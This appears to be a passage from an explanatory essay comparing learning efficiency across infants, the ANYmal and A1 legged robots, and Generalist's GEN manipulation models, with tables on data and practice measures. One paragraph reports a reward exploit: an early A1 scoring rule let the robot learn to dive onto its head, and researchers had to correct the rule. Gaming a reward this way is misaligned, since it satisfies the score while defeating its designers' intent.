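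The six-hour figure is the weakest assumption. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* estimates that toddlers take about 9,000 steps a day, which would make 810,000 in 90 days. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues point out in *Variations in Infants’ Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion* that researchers have yet to measure a whole day's movement precisely. Some infants take dozens of steps an hour and others several thousand, and they move more with a toy stroller to push than with a shape sorter. One infant's total could easily be half or twice the estimate.

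It is also unclear when an infant has learned to walk. Hoch and colleagues use the first day that a caregiver sees the infant cross three metres without stopping or falling. By that standard, an infant may be able to walk before taking most of the million steps. But new walkers are still very bad at it. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda describe experiments in which new walkers went straight over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75 percent of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them.

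The variety of the practice matters as well as the amount. Infants curve, stop, double back and step sideways even when nothing is in their way. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps by training teams of simulated soccer robots to walk along different paths. The team that practised on infants' paths consistently beat teams that practised on straight lines, circles or squares, over 1,000 matches against each. The robots could already walk slowly before this training, so the experiment is evidence about improving a walk rather than learning to walk.

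### Four thousand robots at once

A robot can practise walking in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can train at the same time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal this way on a single graphics card.

They ran 4,096 simulated copies, all with the same policy. In each round, every copy carried out 24 commands, which took about half a second of simulated time. A scoring rule gave points for moving at the requested speed and in the requested direction, and took points away for jerky movements, wasted effort and collisions. The software then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely, and all the copies continued with the new version. After 1,500 rounds, the total was:

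4,096 copies × 24 commands × 1,500 rounds ≈ 147 million commands

At 50 commands a second, this is 819 hours, or 34 days, of nonstop practice, completed in under 20 minutes of real time. Each copy practised for only 12 minutes, but every copy's falls helped improve the policy they all shared.

In simulation, the trained policy climbed steps 20 centimetres high almost every time. The real ANYmal could also go up and down stairs, although the researchers had to limit its speed because its map of the ground was much less accurate than the simulator's. The policy did not change once it was on the real robot.

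The researchers did a lot of preparation that isn't counted in the 20 minutes. The scoring rule had nine parts, and they adjusted the weights of those parts because some early policies dragged a leg. They supplied a model of how ANYmal's motors respond, and a course that became harder for each copy as that copy improved. They also pushed the copies at random and varied the friction of the ground so that the policy would cope with a real floor.

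### Twenty minutes in a park

Other robots have needed far more simulated practice. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) mention a robot dog that needed about four and a half months of simulated experience, and a robot hand that needed 13,000 years to learn to solve a Rubik's cube. (They put the ANYmal experiment at 80 hours, a tenth of what that experiment's own figures imply.) They wanted to know whether a real robot could learn to walk without any simulated practice at walking.

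The robot dog, an A1 from the Chinese company Unitree, began with about a minute of random movements. A policy running on a laptop then sent it 20 commands a second. After each command, the software used stored experience to make 20 updates to its estimate of which movements work, so it learned much more from each second of practice than older methods did.

At first the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it was inching forward, and after ten it was taking large steps but losing its balance. In all four attempts on flat ground, it could walk within 20 minutes. It also learned on a foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a layer of bark about 30 centimetres deep, where it had to kick its way forward. Each time it needed about 20,000 commands, or 17 minutes of data.

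The A1 also had help from a separate policy, already trained in another project, that got it back on its feet after each fall. The researchers also restricted each joint to a small range of angles, and a simulated robot without this restriction made no progress. They chose other settings in simulation. When the robot reached the edge of the training area, they picked it up and turned it round. An early version of the scoring rule rewarded forward speed relative to the robot's own orientation, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, so they had to correct the rule.

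ANYmal's policy used about 7,000 times as many commands as the A1's, but it did not necessarily learn 7,000 times less efficiently. It learned to climb stairs, cross obstacles and go in whatever direction it was told, while the A1 learned to go forward on one surface at a time. Rudin and colleagues also had little reason to limit practice, since they could get more of it so easily.

The A1 learns to walk much faster than an infant, but it has four legs, motors that are strong enough from the start and a body that does not grow while it is learning. An infant has to balance on two legs and almost immediately uses walking to do other things. In one study that Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda describe, 13-month-old walkers picked up and carried objects 43 times an hour.

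### Half a million hours of handling

Simulated practice has been less useful for handling objects, so robot companies rely heavily on recordings of people operating robots or using their own hands.

| Model | Recordings used in general training | Extra data for each task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (April 2025) | About 400 hours from the same kind of robot, plus other robot and web data | Varies | 83% on tests similar to its training |
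| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 hours | Not comparable | 64% on three repetitive jobs |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 hours | About 1 hour | 99% on the same three jobs |
| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Total not published | One demonstration, or 5 minutes of data | 59% or 83% on ten short tasks |

π0.5 learned from more data than the 400 hours suggest. When Physical Intelligence left recordings from stationary robots in other homes out of the training data, the share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 86 to 66 percent. Much of its ability therefore came from data recorded on robots with different bodies.

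The other three models come from the robotics company Generalist. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. For GEN-1, people wore inexpensive devices that recorded their hands as they worked, and the general training included no robot data. The model then had to learn both a robot's body and a new job from about an hour of robot data.

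Generalist tested GEN-1 on the repetitive jobs of folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model with no general training, so the half-million hours of general training clearly helped. Generalist says that some other tasks it tried did not reach the same success rate. Half a million hours is nearly six times the waking hours a 16-year-old has lived. By comparison, the organisers of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied about 20 hours of demonstrations per task.

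### Learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5 provides some of the best evidence so far that a robot can learn a new task quickly. The model's memory holds the last 30 seconds of what it has sensed and done. An operator can put a 3- to 12-second recording of someone doing a task into that memory, and the robot then attempts the task immediately, without retraining.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that this worked 59 percent of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zipper and taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83 percent with five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small adjustments to the model. Robot models have often needed tens of thousands of such adjustments.

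The robot could also depart from what it had seen in training. After training on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million scenes from the general training and found nothing that closely resembled this.

No robot in the earlier cases showed this kind of physical adaptation so quickly, but the tasks were simple and took only a few seconds. Skills learned from a single recording were also more brittle than those learned through retraining. Generalist says it did not build the test tasks into the general training, but it also chose demonstrations without regard to what that training contained, so the model may have seen similar tasks. The company gives no success rate for the same ten tasks with only a written instruction, so it is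 hard to tell how much the robot learned from the demonstration and how much the demonstration merely indicated which familiar skill to use. Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

The same could be true of a person. Someone who opens an unfamiliar jar after seeing it done once has already handled hundreds of other jars. It would be more useful to compare people and robots on tasks that are unfamiliar to both, such as untying an unusual knot or operating a latch designed for the test.

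### A person at the controls

Dwarkesh Patel also argues that robots learn slowly. He says a person can learn to remotely operate any humanoid or robot arm "within hours", but that millions of hours of demonstrations have not enabled AI to do complex, open-ended work with the same machines.

Patel cites no measurement of how long people take to learn to operate a robot arm. In the joystick study by Chaiken and colleagues, participants improved a great deal at a helicopter game with about an hour of practice, which gives a rough idea of how quickly people learn unfamiliar controls in general. In Butter-Bench, three people did well with controls they had never used, but that robot had wheels and no arm. "Within hours" is plausible for simple jobs with a well-designed arm, but much less certain for threading a needle or for operating a humanoid with dozens of joints. To measure this properly,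 researchers could give 30 beginners the same arm and record how long each took to succeed in, say, eight attempts out of ten.

Patel's point is useful even without an exact learning time, because an experienced operator can show what the hardware can do. Suppose an operator and a policy use the same arm and cameras to attempt the same 100 arrangements of dishes. The operator succeeds with 90 and the policy with 40, so the operator succeeds with at least 50 of the 60 arrangements where the policy fails. The arm is good enough for those 50, and the fault lies in control, meaning the software's perception, decisions or commands to the arm.

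This works only if the operator has the same view as the policy's cameras. An operator standing next to the robot can lean over to look behind a plate, so the policy might fail where the operator succeeds because a camera is badly placed.

If the operator also fails, the arm may still be good enough, because remote control is a handicap. Generalist says operators work slowly because they cannot feel forces through the controls, their view is poor and there is a delay. An operator may crush a paper cup that a policy with a pressure sensor could hold. GEN-1 can work faster than the people in its demonstrations, so an operator's performance is not the limit of what a robot can do. Some BEHAVIOR tasks contained a precise step that operators rarely managed and the 2025 winners' policy always failed. Those failures could have come from the simulated hardware, the controls or the policy.

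Patel also concludes that AI learns far less efficiently than people do. That conclusion requires a further step, because an operator already knows from experience what a clean plate looks like and where plates go. She has to learn only how her hand movements correspond to the gripper's. GEN-1 is a closer match for her than a policy trained from scratch, because it had learned about handling objects from people's hands before it controlled a robot. It then needed about an hour of robot data, which is well within Patel's "hours".

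But GEN-1 needed that hour for each job, whereas a person who has learned to operate the arm can fold a box, pack a phone and then try a task that is new to her. This difference is the strongest part of Patel's comparison, and GEN-1.5 has narrowed it only for tasks that last a few seconds.

### Four ways to count

The next table compares four learners by clock time, total practice (summed across all simulated copies), number of attempts and human demonstration. Each step counts as an attempt, and both robots are assumed to have taken two steps a second. The table shows how much the ranking of the learners depends on the measure, but it cannot show which learner is best because their tasks differ.

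| Learner | Clock time | Total practice | Attempts | Human demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant, first three months of walking | 90 days | 540 hours | 1 million steps | No recordings, but a year of seeing people walk |
| ANYmal, simulated | Under 20 minutes | 819 hours | 6 million steps | None |
| A1, real | 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 2,000 steps | None |
| GEN-1.5, one short task | Seconds | None on the task | None before the test | 3–12 seconds, plus its general training |

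ANYmal learned much faster than the infant and slightly faster than the A1 by clock time, but it needed the most total practice of the four. It needed 1.5 times as much practice as the infant, and the gap grows to nearly six times when counted in attempts, because infants spend about two thirds of their playtime sitting or standing still. GEN-1.5 ranks first on all three measures, but it used the most human demonstration if its general training was anything like GEN-1's half-million hours.

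Different developers care about different measures. A company that trains in simulation pays for computing, so it cares about clock time, while one with a single fragile robot wants as few falls as possible. If people have to record demonstrations of every new job, the cost depends on how many hours they record.

The most relevant measure of physical adaptation is how much more practice a learner needs when it meets something new. ANYmal's policy had stopped learning before the robot took its first real step. If one of the robot's legs weakened, the existing policy would have to cope unchanged, or the researchers would have to retrain it. The A1 could keep learning with a weakened leg, just as an infant can keep learning as its legs change from month to month.
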